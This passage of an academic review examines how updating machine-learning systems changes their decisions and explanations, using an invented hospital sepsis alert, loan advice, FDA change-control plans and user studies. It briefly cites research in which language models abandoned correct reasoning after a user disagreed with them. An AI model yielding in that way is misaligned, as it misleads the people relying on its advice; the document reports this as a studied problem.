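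*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar simulation at a general hospital, which tested a model on 455,496 visits. The frozen model was wrong by an average of 7.42 beds a day, compared with 4.0 to 4.5 for models retrained every three or six months. Retraining slowed the decline in accuracy but didn't stop it, since the retrained models' errors also grew over the six years.

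Both simulations cover the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably made the data shift faster than usual. Neither included staff who had to adjust to each new version, so the simulations measure a hospital's gains from updating but not the losses to its operators.

A frozen system can also disrupt its users' work. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes how a widely used sepsis alert fired more often early in the pandemic, which probably disrupted care. Nurses using such an alert would have to adjust even if nobody had changed the software.

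Some systems don't decline, though, and retraining isn't always the right response when one does. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found worse performance over time in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but treats decline as a risk rather than a certainty. It recommends finding the cause before retraining. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, updating a clinical model when a monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule or, during the pandemic, keeping it locked. A hospital that updates only when it has a reason will also give its nurses fewer new versions to learn.

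### Update opacity

Updates create a problem that Hatherley calls update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a system cannot say why, in general, the current version gives output y for input x when an earlier version gave output z for the same input. He treats it as a special case of inference opacity, in which experts cannot say why a model gives y for x. Because update opacity concerns two versions, a nurse can have a good explanation of what version 2 does and still be unable to tell why it differs from version 1.

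In one of Hatherley's cases, a doctor enters a patient's findings into a diagnostic system and gets diagnosis x. The developers then update the system. When another patient arrives with the same findings and a medical history that matches in every relevant way, the system gives diagnosis y.

In his other case, the doctor works at two hospitals that use the same product, and each hospital's copy learns from its own patients. On the same day, the doctor enters identical findings at both hospitals and gets x at one and y at the other. Copies diverge like this only if each site updates separately, using different data or the same data in a different order.

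Either way, the doctor has to decide which diagnosis to believe, and always choosing the newest version is not safe. Hatherley cites research showing that extra training data can sometimes lower a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it serves worst. He expects some users to defer to the latest version anyway, because they are tired or assume that newer means better. Wang and Yin's participants tended to assume this when they noticed the explanations had changed.

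Ferrario and Hatherley add that update opacity depends on the user as well as the system. An update may be opaque to a clinician because nobody recorded what changed, because she has no time to find the record during acute care, or because the record is too long or technical to help her. The developers of the hospital alert may know why patient A no longer sets it off while the nurse has no idea.

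Update opacity is different from explanation instability. For patient C, the reason changed but the decision did not, so the nurses had no changed output to make sense of. If the hospital had told its nurses that the alert now used breathing rate instead of heart rate because of the new drug, the explanations would have been just as unstable, but the nurses would have understood why patient A's alert had disappeared. Leaving the old text on the screen instead made the explanations look stable and hid the change.

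### Experts change their minds too

Hatherley considers the objection that people who complain about AI updates are applying a double standard, because they accept similar changes from humans. Human experts change their views without telling their colleagues, and someone who asks the same expert for advice twice may get contradictory answers. Medical bodies regularly revise their guidelines for diseases such as diabetes and cancer, and the doctors who follow these guidelines may not know why they changed.

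He replies first that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment for health workers changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful.

He then argues that AI systems deserve more concern than people do. Anyone can ask a human expert why her advice has changed, and she may be able to point to a small difference in the situation. With a model, a minor change in training data can alter the output dramatically for reasons that are hard to discover. A single system can also influence millions of decisions at once, and its users tend to accept automated advice without looking for more evidence.

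The point about asking questions is weaker than it seems, because a language model can also answer questions about its advice. Its answers may not be faithful, but Myers and Chater point out that people often invent their reasons after the fact too.

Scale is a stronger objection to the comparison with individual experts than to the comparison with guidelines, since a revised guideline can also change the treatment of millions of people. But a revised guideline normally has a date, and a doctor can compare it with the previous edition and look up the evidence. Hatherley notes that AI developers often neglect to revise their documentation when they update a model. The comparison with guidelines therefore does less to excuse AI systems than to show how their developers could handle change better.

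### How many explanations an update has to change

Good documentation can make an update easier to understand, but it can't keep the explanations the same. If readers can work out the decisions from the explanations, a large enough update has to change some of those explanations. A short calculation gives the minimum that must change.

Suppose an operator sees a patient's readings and the system's explanation, but not the decision, and tries to infer the decision. She does this for the same set of cases before and after an update to the system, and gets at most a share e of them wrong each time. The update changes the decision in a share c of the cases.

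Consider a case where the explanation stays the same. The operator sees the same readings and the same words before and after the update, so she infers the same decision both times. If the decision has changed, she must be wrong about at least one of the two versions. Each case with a new decision and an old explanation therefore uses up at least one error. The two versions together allow errors in a share of at most e + e = 2e, so no more than 2e of the cases can combine a new decision with an old explanation. The explanation must change in all the other cases with new decisions:

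share of explanations that must change ≥ c − 2e

Suppose a new version of the policy changes the decisions for 80 of 1,000 patients, and the error rate is 1 per cent. Each version can have up to 10 errors, or 20 in total, so at least 80 − 20 = 60 explanations must change.

Now suppose the developers report that only 20 explanations changed. Then for at least 60 patients the decision changed but the explanation did not, and each of these cases is an error under one version or the other. At least one version therefore has 30 or more errors, a rate of at least 3 per cent instead of the promised 1 per cent. An auditor could discover this by comparing the two versions' decisions and explanations, without looking inside the model.

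The decision has to be covered up when two explanations are compared, because otherwise a trivial change of wording would be enough to make them count as different. "Alert: lactate high" and "No alert: lactate high" are different texts, but they give the same reason for opposite decisions.

The result is only a minimum, because reasons can also change when decisions do not, as they did for patient C and in Wang and Yin's experiments. The calculation also assumes that the operator interprets the same words the same way after the update. The hospital could keep the text "lactate high" unchanged, but its nurses would then have to learn a new meaning for it.

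#### Why better accuracy means new explanations

A system can't become more accurate without changing decisions. If its accuracy rises by five percentage points, at least 5 per cent of its decisions must have changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an update fixed 110 errors and introduced 60, so 170 decisions changed and the number of correct decisions rose from 800 to 850. If e is 1 per cent, at least 150 explanations must change.

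An update with no new errors would therefore have a perfect compatibility score, but it would still have changed 50 decisions and at least 30 explanations. Avoiding new errors reduces the conflict between accuracy and stability, but cannot remove it when the improvement is larger than 2e.

### Gaining stability by saying less

The minimum falls as e rises. If an operator misreads 20 per cent of the explanations under each version, an update could change 40 per cent of the decisions without changing any explanations. Developers can therefore make explanations more stable by making them less informative.

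Suppose the hospital's screen shows a rule for every patient, including those who don't trigger an alert. It could show the exact rule for each version, or one vaguer rule for both versions: "The system alerts when lactate and at least one other reading are high." Anyone who reads the vaguer rule will expect an alert for all three patients.

| Rule on the screen | Misread under version 1 | Misread under version 2 | Explanations that must change | Explanations that do change |
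|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | none | none | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vaguer rule | patient B | patient A | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The update changes the decision for A and B, so c is 2/3. With the exact rule, e is 0, and at least two explanations have to change. With the vaguer rule, e is 1/3, and the minimum share of explanations that have to change is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. The vaguer rule looks stable, but a nurse who relies on it will be wrong about one patient in three.

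A bank could similarly make a stability score more flattering, without reporting anything false, by requiring only rough agreement between explanations. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) retrained small neural networks after adding random noise to the data. For one set of loan applications, they used a version of SHAP to rank the features and compared each applicant's top five before and after retraining. On average, 70 per cent of these features stayed in the top five and kept the same sign, but all five did so for only 9 per cent of applicants.

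#### Fixed aims and changing reasons

Some vague statements are useful because they describe a system's aim. Versions 1 and 2 of the hospital alert share the aim of warning nurses about patients who may be deteriorating, although they use different readings. Similarly, the doctor who changes a treatment after reading *The Lancet* is still trying to make her patient better.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change to a high-risk system's intended purpose is a "substantial modification", and the provider must have the system assessed again. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The purpose can therefore stay fixed while the policy changes within limits set in advance.

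A stated aim can't replace reasons for individual cases, because a nurse can't use it to predict whether patient B will set off the alert. It does let her judge an update by asking whether breathing rate is a sensible sign of deterioration.

A change in the system's aim may also matter more than any change in its reasons. Suppose hospital managers retrained the alert to reduce transfers to intensive care. Many alerts and explanations might stay the same, so a stability score would hardly fall. Yet the nurses would have a better reason to object than if the alert had only switched from heart rate to breathing rate.

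### What happens to old explanations

An operator often has only an old explanation, such as a printed guide or a letter sent last year. Ozechi used card transactions in date order to test how well old explanations describe an updated fraud detector. Ozechi trained one detector on the first 60 per cent of the data, then another for each of four later periods, using all the data up to that point. Ozechi then repeated the test of replacing an explanation's top five features with typical values on the updated detectors.

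The features from the old detector's explanations moved the score 72% to 77% as far as those from the updated detector's explanations, and 14 to 16 times as far as five features chosen at random. The old explanations were less precise but still useful. Ozechi recommends generating new explanations after every update when someone needs an accurate account of the current system.

Over half the features had shifted since the first period, but two tests detected no change in the relationship between the features and fraud. The explanations therefore lost fidelity even though fraud itself apparently looked the same. This can happen because the detector looks for unusual transactions without using fraud labels, and whether a transaction is unusual depends on the other transactions.

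The gap was already there in the first period and did not grow. Much of it may therefore have come from retraining itself rather than from the shift in the data. Retraining a detector on the same data with a different random seed would have helped separate the two. The study also covers only one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method.

#### Advice that expires

Model updates are especially a problem for counterfactual explanations because people act on these explanations. A borrower who learns that she would have got a loan with a higher income may spend a year trying to earn more, and the bank may have a different model by the time she applies again.

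Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, measured how quickly such advice stops working. They trained classifiers on 1,000 artificial cases and generated counterfactuals with a method designed to keep them valid when the model changes. They then updated the classifiers on 2,000 more cases while the correct decisions gradually changed. The table shows the share of the original advice that still worked after these updates, averaged over five repeats.

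| Artificial data | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating hyperplane | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Sine | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SEA | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the rotating hyperplane data, the boundary between the two decisions rotates over time, so advice that once led to the desired decision can stop doing so. Methods for making counterfactuals robust usually prepare for one limited change to the model, but here the changes accumulated. Very little of the advice based on the SEA data became invalid, however, so the results don't support a general rule about how long advice lasts. All the data were artificial and had few features, and the researchers describe the work as an initial proof of concept.

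They also tried repairing the advice when a counterfactual stopped working or came close to it. Their program moved the counterfactual towards recent cases that had received the desired decision, while pulling it back towards the person's actual situation. At the end, between 95 and 100 per cent of the repaired advice worked.

However, repaired advice can differ from the advice a borrower has already followed. She may spend a year raising her income to the figure in the bank's first letter, only to receive a second letter with a higher figure. If giving a reason is like making a promise, as Schauer argues, the bank may owe her something even though both letters were true when it sent them.

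#### The same decisions with different explanations

Explanations can also change a great deal when the decisions do not. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three neural networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. They compared heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the decision, before and after fine-tuning the networks. To rule out effects from changed decisions, they used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

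Overlap was measured as the area highlighted in both heat maps divided by the area highlighted in either one. A score of 1 means that both maps highlight the same area. The average overlap ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, depending on the method used to draw the heat maps.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
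| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with one explanation method and DenseNet201 with the other. A developer could choose whichever method gave the better result, and Elangovan and Ting argue that nobody should claim a model has stable explanations without naming the method. Because the two methods' results differ, it is also unclear how much the networks' reasoning changed. Fine-tuning here was the second stage of the original training, so an update to a system already in use might have a smaller effect.

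#### Small changes that add up

When developers update a system often, each update may change the explanations only slightly. Sengupta and colleagues' retraining score averages the change between each version and the next, so it can be low even when the total change across versions is large.

Suppose ten updates gradually turn patient C's SHAP scores under version 1 into those under version 2. Each update moves 0.05 from heart rate to breathing rate. If drift is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, it is 0.1 for each update, and the reliability score of 1/(1 + drift) is 0.91. But between versions 1 and 2, the drift is 1 and the reliability score is 0.5. A nurse returning from a long leave would face the whole change at once, so a hospital should also compare the current version with the one its staff trained on.

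### Earlier attempts to steady explanations

Two papers from 2023 studied how training affects the stability of explanations. *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP* (Cossu, Spinnato et al., 2023) examined continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. A common remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. The paper compared the SHAP scores of models trained with replay with those of a model trained on all the data at once.

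On two sets of images, replay kept the scores for the correct class much closer to the comparison model's. The test on recordings of spoken words used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. Replay raised this network's accuracy from about 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent, but its SHAP scores moved further from the comparison model's than they did without replay. Preserving a model's accuracy therefore does not necessarily preserve its explanations. A network whose recurrent part stayed fixed during training was about as accurate and had steadier explanations.

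Meyer and colleagues worked out which training choices should help. They first limited how far a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can move when developers fine-tune it on new data:

change in parameters ≤ √(L × d / γ) + a small constant

Here d is the distance between the old and new data, and L measures how strongly the model responds to small changes in its input. The developer chooses γ, the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. Quadrupling γ halves the square root. The change in the explanations is at most the change in the parameters multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the explanations are to the parameters, which is lower for smoother models.

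The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, but experiments were consistent with its conclusion. In one, the researchers trained a model on life-expectancy data from before 2012, then retrained it from scratch with later years included. They used gradients as explanations, which show how much the output responds to a small change in each input. After retraining, the gradients changed by an average of 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a little and 0.003 with more.

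Those figures exaggerate the benefit, because weight decay shrinks the gradients and therefore any difference between them. But stronger weight decay also improved agreement about the top five features, which does not depend on the gradients' overall size. Meyer and colleagues advise developers to use smooth models and as much weight decay as they can without losing accuracy, and to fine-tune a model rather than retrain it from scratch.

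### Needless change and required change

Such training methods help only with changes that the update did not need. Apart from sampling noise in the explanation tool, explanations change after an update for two reasons. Sometimes retraining produces a different policy that works no better than one closer to the original would have. Faithful explanations must then change, but the developers could have avoided the new policy. In other cases, the policy changes because the system had to learn from new data, a discovered error or a new rule. Only an unfaithful or uninformative explanation could then stay the same.

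The hospital's update contained a good deal of needless change. Suppose again that all three patients really are deteriorating. The developers could have built a version 3 that fires when lactate is high and either heart rate or breathing rate is high. It would alert nurses to all three patients, while version 2 misses patient A. Only patient B's decision would differ from version 1's, and "lactate and heart rate high" would still be a true and sufficient reason for the alerts for A and C. (Version 3 might cause more false alarms among other patients, so the developers would have to test it.)

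Even version 3 would change some faithful explanations. Patient C's SHAP scores for lactate, heart rate and breathing rate would go from 1/2, 1/2 and 0 to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because breathing rate can now help to set off the alert. How much a faithful explanation has to change therefore depends partly on its type. A sufficient rule can remain true when the policy adds another way to reach the same decision, but a feature attribution has to divide credit among all the features that can contribute to it.

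Developers can estimate how much change is needless by retraining the system on the old data with a new random seed. Any difference in the explanations then comes from retraining or the explanation tool. If this changes 200 explanations in 1,000 and retraining on new data changes 220, most of the disruption probably has little to do with the new data. If the figures are 10 and 220, better training is unlikely to reduce the disruption much. *TRACE* (2026) similarly limits how much worse a new model can do on the old data, and splits that limit into parts due to data shift, the change in the model and the finite size of the datasets.

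Reducing needless change is not always safe, because it can preserve bad reasons. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) criticizes methods that store a model's heat maps and penalize later departures from them. If an image model has begun to recognize birds by the leaves behind them, its stored heat map highlights the leaves, and the penalty reinforces the mistake during further training.

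Their alternative takes its targets from outside the model. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a curved beak, and another program finds these features in the images. Training then rewards the image model for relying on those areas. On photographs of birds, the heat maps overlapped with the labelled parts by 58.8 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent for a method that preserves old heat maps. Accuracy on images with misleading noise was 64.2 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent. The gain in accuracy matters because training on heat maps could have made the maps look better without changing what the model relied on.

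The overlap figures measure whether the heat maps highlight the right things, not whether they match earlier heat maps. If a model has learned to recognize birds by leaves, a good update should lower its stability score.

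## Ways to change a system without misleading its operators

Developers who have to change a system can limit how much of its behaviour changes, help operators follow the change, or do both. Dix and colleagues describe four strategies. The system can flag a decision that conflicts with an earlier explanation, or flag it and explain the conflict. Developers can constrain a new model so that it tends to agree with past explanations, or enforce those explanations as rules that override the model. They offer these strategies as ideas for further research and report no tests with users.

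### Flagging a conflict

A system that flags conflicts has to store its past decisions and explanations, then compare each new decision with them. Dix and colleagues point to FRANK, a system that people train by labelling cases. FRANK checks each new label against rules drawn from earlier decisions, and a similar check could run on a model's own decisions.

After the update in the invented hospital, patient B's alert could include the line "The alert used to stay silent for patients like this." Patient A is a harder case because version 2 produces no alert to attach a line to. The hospital would need a separate notice for patients who have lost an alert, since a nurse is most likely to overlook them.

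A flag also doesn't show which decision is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the update fixed 110 errors and introduced 60. A system that flagged every changed decision would raise 170 flags, and the new decision would be right in 110 of those cases. An operator who always went back to the old decision would lose all the accuracy the update had gained.

### Explaining the conflict

Dix and colleagues suggest explaining a changed decision by searching the new training data for a case that is similar to the old one but doesn't fit the old explanation. For patient B, the screen might show that several recent patients with high lactate and a normal pulse deteriorated while taking a drug that slows the heart. A nurse can judge whether that makes sense. But there may be no such case. In a neural network, new data can alter low-level features that the network also uses for very different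 inputs, so a decision about one patient may change because of records that look nothing like hers.

Hatherley calls for "bi-factual" explanations of why one thing happened in one case and something else in a similar case. A doctor might ask why the current version gave her patient one diagnosis when the previous version gave a similar patient another. A counterfactual explanation can't answer this, because it compares the patient with an imaginary one under a single version. Researchers have so far given little attention to building tools that compare two real cases across versions.

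Hatherley's main objection to his own proposal is that such tools would only approximate what had changed. They might give doctors a plausible but wrong account of the update and make them too confident in a wrong diagnosis. Approximation is also a bigger problem when comparing versions than when explaining one. Suppose a tool's explanations mispredict 5 per cent of each version's decisions, and the versions disagree on 8 per cent of cases. A comparison based on these explanations could be wrong about whether the versions agree in up to 10 per cent of cases, which is more than the share on which they actually disagree.

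Developers can reduce this risk by running both versions on thousands of cases and checking whether the stated difference predicts where their outputs diverge. If the policy is a short rule, as in the hospital example, they can compare the two rules exactly.

Hatherley also worries about overload, since operators would have to read two explanations instead of one. A doctor planning cancer treatment may have time to read both, but a nurse responding to three alarms does not.

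Language models pose another difficulty because they can discuss their own inconsistencies. Dix and colleagues cite research in which models abandoned correct reasoning after a user disagreed with them. A nurse who asks a chatbot why its advice has changed may therefore get an answer shaped by her objection. A better answer would draw on a stored record of the earlier advice and what has changed since.

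Hatherley thinks that, until better tools exist, interpretable models, which are simple enough for users to follow, may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. He argues that any loss of accuracy could be worth it if doctors and the system perform better together. But the hospital alert is about as simple as a model can be, and its update still misled the nurse who read outdated text. A simple model makes the difference between versions easy to explain, but operators still need to be told about it.

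### Constraining the new model

Some training methods produce needlessly different models when a few examples are added. Query-by-Browsing, a program that works out database queries from examples, originally built its decision tree from the top down, so a few new examples could change the first branch and therefore the whole tree. Dix and colleagues describe a variant that evolved the tree instead, which favoured smaller changes.

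They also suggest a method that could work with many kinds of model. A program generates training cases close to an old case but far from the existing training data, and labels them to fit the old explanation. In the hospital, it might generate patients with high lactate and a normal pulse, and label them "no alert". The retrained alert would tend to stay silent for patients like B, whether or not they were deteriorating.

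Keeping the invented cases away from the training data reduces conflicts with real records, but it also puts them where there is the least evidence that the old explanation was correct. Bansal and colleagues' penalty for new errors is safer in this respect, because it protects only the decisions that the old version got right. But the penalty requires correct answers, which Hatherley points out may not exist. For example, doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis or test for it.

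### Enforcing past explanations as rules

The strictest strategy turns each explanation into a rule that replaces the model for similar cases. Dix and colleagues call the area that a rule covers a patch. Their algorithm starts with a model and an empty list of patches, and handles each new case as follows:

1. It searches the list for a patch that covers the case.
2. If it finds one, it uses that patch's rule to produce both the decision and the explanation, without consulting the model.
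3. If it finds none, the model decides and explains. The algorithm turns the explanation into a rule, chooses the area around the case where the rule will apply, and adds this new patch to the list.

Suppose the hospital alert system stores its reasons for not alerting as well as for alerting. It counts a heart rate of 110 beats a minute or more as high. Each patch covers patients whose heart rate is within 15 beats a minute of the original patient's and whose other two signs match that patient's.

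Patient B arrives with a heart rate of 80. The list is empty, so version 1 makes the decision. It raises no alert and gives the reason "heart rate below 110". The algorithm saves the rule "no alert if heart rate is below 110" for patients with high lactate, a high breathing rate and a heart rate between 65 and 95. If the next such patient has a heart rate of 90, the saved rule applies, and the system again raises no alert for the same reason. Patients A and C, who both have a heart rate of 120, get alerts and patches of their own.

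Within a patch, the explanation is perfectly faithful because it is now the policy, so a careless explanation can cause wrong decisions. If the algorithm had saved only "lactate high" as the reason for A's alert, the alert would also fire for a similar patient with a heart rate of 107, and version 1 would not have raised an alert for that patient.

#### How the rules preserve an old error

The developers now install version 2 and keep the patches. The old rules still trigger alerts for patients A and C and suppress the alert for patient B, so all three get the same decisions as under version 1. If all three are deteriorating, the rules prevent version 2 from missing patient A, but they also preserve version 1's failure to detect patient B, whose deterioration version 2 would have detected.

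Dix and colleagues propose keeping a patch after an update only if none of the new training records are close to it. That would probably remove patient B's patch, since many of the new records come from patients taking the drug that slows the heart. But a busy hospital will have new records close to almost every patch, so this test would also remove many good patches, perhaps including patient A's. Developers could instead remove only the patches that the new records contradict. An error affecting a rare type of patient could still remain for years, because no new record would contradict it.

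#### Jumps at the edges

Suppose patient B's patch survives. A patient with high lactate, a high breathing rate and a heart rate of 95 gets no alert because she is inside the patch. At 96 she is outside it, so version 2 applies and the alert fires. Neither version alone would switch at 96, because version 1 switches at 110 and version 2 doesn't use heart rate. If her heart rate varied between 94 and 97 during the night, the alert would keep starting and stopping for no medical reason.

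Patches can also overlap. If version 2 fires for a similar patient with a heart rate of 100, the algorithm creates a patch from 85 to 115. A patient with a heart rate of 90 is then in two patches with opposite decisions. Dix and colleagues recognize that developers would need a rule for choosing between patches or would have to shrink one. They also warn that instability at the boundaries may increase if developers don't constrain the new model as well.

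### Notes issued with each update

Hatherley suggests that developers issue an "update card" with each new version. It would describe changes in performance, in the people represented in the training data, in known biases and limits, and in the system's "point of view", such as whether it now diagnoses a disease more readily. The hospital's card might read:

> From 3 March, the alert uses breathing rate instead of heart rate, because many patients now take a drug that slows the heart. It no longer fires for patients with high lactate and a fast pulse if their breathing rate is normal. You will need to check these patients yourself.

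The last two sentences of the sample card are the most useful to a nurse because they identify patients like A and tell her what to do about them. A statement that accuracy had risen by two percentage points would not help her with any particular patient. Hatherley similarly objects that update cards describe a model's general characteristics rather than how its reasoning has changed. The sample card avoids this problem only because the policy is simple enough to describe in a sentence.

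Frequent updates would defeat the purpose of the cards. Hatherley considers them impractical to maintain for a system that changes every other day. Even if developers managed it, few nurses would read 180 cards a year. He adds that cards, like extra explanations, could overload their readers.

A bare notice that something has changed is quicker to read but has a different effect. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites a study in which just telling users about an update helped repair their trust after the system had failed, but restoring trust is useful only if the new version deserves it.

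### Showing people where two versions differ

In the same paper, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested whether people can tell a good update from a bad one. Participants watched a computer agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. A blue ball added 4 points and a green one added 2, while a red ball subtracted 2, lava subtracted 3 and each step subtracted 0.1. Before watching, participants learned the rules, passed a short quiz and played three practice games.

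Over five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected any move they disagreed with. The researchers had trained six policies with different preferences in advance. After each round, the program compared the policies close to the current one and picked whichever best matched all the participant's corrections so far. Participants knew that an update could easily make the agent worse overall.

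The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. They randomly assigned participants to one of four ways of presenting the update.

| Group | What participants saw after each update | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A text notice, after which the new policy took over automatically | 69 |
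| Same board | Both policies playing on the board the participant had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | Both policies playing on a board chosen at random from 18 | 76 |
| Contrasting board | Both policies playing on a board where their scores differed most | 73 |

Everyone outside the control group then chose which policy to keep. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score across all 18 boards. The contrasting-board group chose correctly more often than each of the others (p = 0.003 against the same-board group and p < 0.0001 against the other two). The control group made no choices, so it shows what happens when people accept every update. Its updates improved the average score 65 per cent of the time.

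The same-board group was best at judging which policy was better on the board it had corrected, although its lead over the control group was not significant. When an update helped on that board, this same-board group chose correctly 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the contrasting-board group.

#### When the update did harm

The two groups differed most when the new policy was worse across the 18 boards. The contrasting-board group correctly rejected it 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for the same-board group, which is worse than chance. A likely reason is that the program chose each update to fit the participant's corrections, so a bad policy was most likely to look good on the corrected board. When the update helped overall, the contrasting-board group did only slightly better.

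The contrasting-board group also ended up with better agents, whose final policies scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. Participants then chose whether to play a last game for a bonus themselves or let the agent play it. The contrasting-board group was the only one in which people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than people who chose to play themselves. This group also chose the agent most often, though the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the random-board group.

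Participants' satisfaction ratings did not reflect these benefits. On a seven-point scale, the same-board group rated its demonstrations 4.98 and the contrasting-board group rated its own 4.90, not a significant difference. The same-board group gave higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of its corrections. A developer relying on user ratings would have had no reason to choose the method that best exposed harmful updates.

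#### What carries over to a hospital

For the hospital alert, a contrasting board corresponds to a patient for whom the two versions make different decisions. A training session should show nurses patients A and B, with both versions' decisions side by side. Patient C gets an alert from both versions, so using C as the example would make the update look harmless.

The researchers knew the exact value of every ball and step, so they could calculate which policy was better on each board. A hospital can easily find patients on whom two versions disagree, but it may not know which version is right until it learns what happened to those patients. A single striking example can also mislead. If an update helps 99 patients and harms one severely, showing only the patient with the greatest contrast will make the update look bad.

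*Assessing Policy Updates* acknowledges that the grid is far simpler than real work, that its participants were not experts, and that it measured trust only after all five rounds. Its overall comparisons of accuracy may also look more certain than they are. It reports a statistic of 24,771 for the comparison with the same-board group, but if each person in the two groups of 73 and 62 had one score, the statistic could not exceed 73 × 62 = 4,526. The test therefore seems to have counted every choice separately, as if choices by the same person were independent. The gap for harmful updates is still large and is some of the most direct evidence that how an update is presented can help people reject a bad one. But the participants saw only behaviour and no stated reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would also help.

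### Scheduled releases, version labels and rollback

Developers can also make updates easier to follow by releasing them on a schedule. In the simulation at Perth Children's Hospital, monthly retraining was almost as accurate as weekly retraining. A hospital with similar results could retrain monthly, so that its staff would have to learn 12 versions a year instead of 52.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, advises manufacturers on releases in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Manufacturers can time changes to minimize disruption to clinical work. A change with little effect on users may need only a release note, while a major one may need a warning in advance. The labelling, including the device's instructions, should describe the version the user has and omit planned changes that are not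 yet in use.

Accurate labels matter even more when versions differ between sites. IMDRF allows for local changes that suit one hospital or even one patient, although some countries may not permit them. With accurate labels, the doctor in Hatherley's example who gets different diagnoses at two hospitals would at least know that she was using two versions.

If an update goes wrong, the developers can roll it back by reinstalling the previous version. This works best when they act quickly, because operators have to adapt to a rollback just as they do to any other update. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose the operator has fully adapted to the new version and accepts its recommendations on the 850 cases it gets right. The old version is right on only 740 of those, so a rollback would cause 110 errors until she relearned it, compared with the 60 caused by the original update. A rollback would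 also bring back whatever problem had prompted the update.

### Change plans approved in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. A manufacturer normally needs new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get a set of changes approved in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

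One of the FDA's examples resembles the invented hospital alert. As Healthcare Dive describes it, software in an intensive care unit uses heart, blood pressure and oxygen readings to detect when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms while catching at least as many unstable patients. It would then collect data, retrain it and test whether false alarms had fallen significantly.

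A test like this could miss the problem with the invented hospital's update. If all three patients are deteriorating, each version catches two of them, so the share caught does not change. That share measures how many patients the alert catches but not which ones. A manufacturer could add to its plan a minimum compatibility score and a requirement to identify groups of patients who would lose alerts.

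Two lawyers, Brown and Szewczyk (2025), report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new application. FDA's 2024 version, which the current guidance replaced, gives more detail on both. Labelling should tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an approved change plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. As the manufacturer makes changes, it should describe them, summarize the device's current performance and explain how users will learn of updates, for example through a version history. A change that isn't in the plan, or that is made without following the agreed methods, will probably need a new authorization. Switching from heart rate to breathing rate would therefore be hard to fit into a plan that covered only retraining on the same readings.

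This framework barely covers explanations. IMDRF's list of what a plan might cover when testing a change includes data, inputs, outputs, performance measures and acceptance criteria, but not the reasons the software gives its users. A manufacturer could meet every accuracy criterion and still show version 1's explanations with version 2's alerts. It could prevent this by testing the explanations as it tests the decisions, and holding back the release if the explanations fail.

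Change plans also don't cover every system. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software counts as a medical device. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the revised guidance no longer discusses the level of automation or how urgent the decision is, so more software can fall outside the rules. Yet operators are least likely to catch a misleading explanation when they are short of time and inclined to trust the software.

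Generative AI is even harder to regulate in this way, because its outputs can vary between runs and a device may depend on another company's model. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that asks for views on such devices but sets no policy. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. If the supplier changes that model without notice, the explanations could change while the version number on the hospital's screen stays the same.

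### How courts treat a change of position

American courts have faced a similar problem with government agencies, which must be able to change policies that people rely on. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court reviewed the Federal Communications Commission's decision to treat even a single swear word on air as potentially indecent. The commission had previously tolerated isolated swear words. The Court ruled that an agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change, the law permits the new policy, and there are good reasons for it. The agency doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

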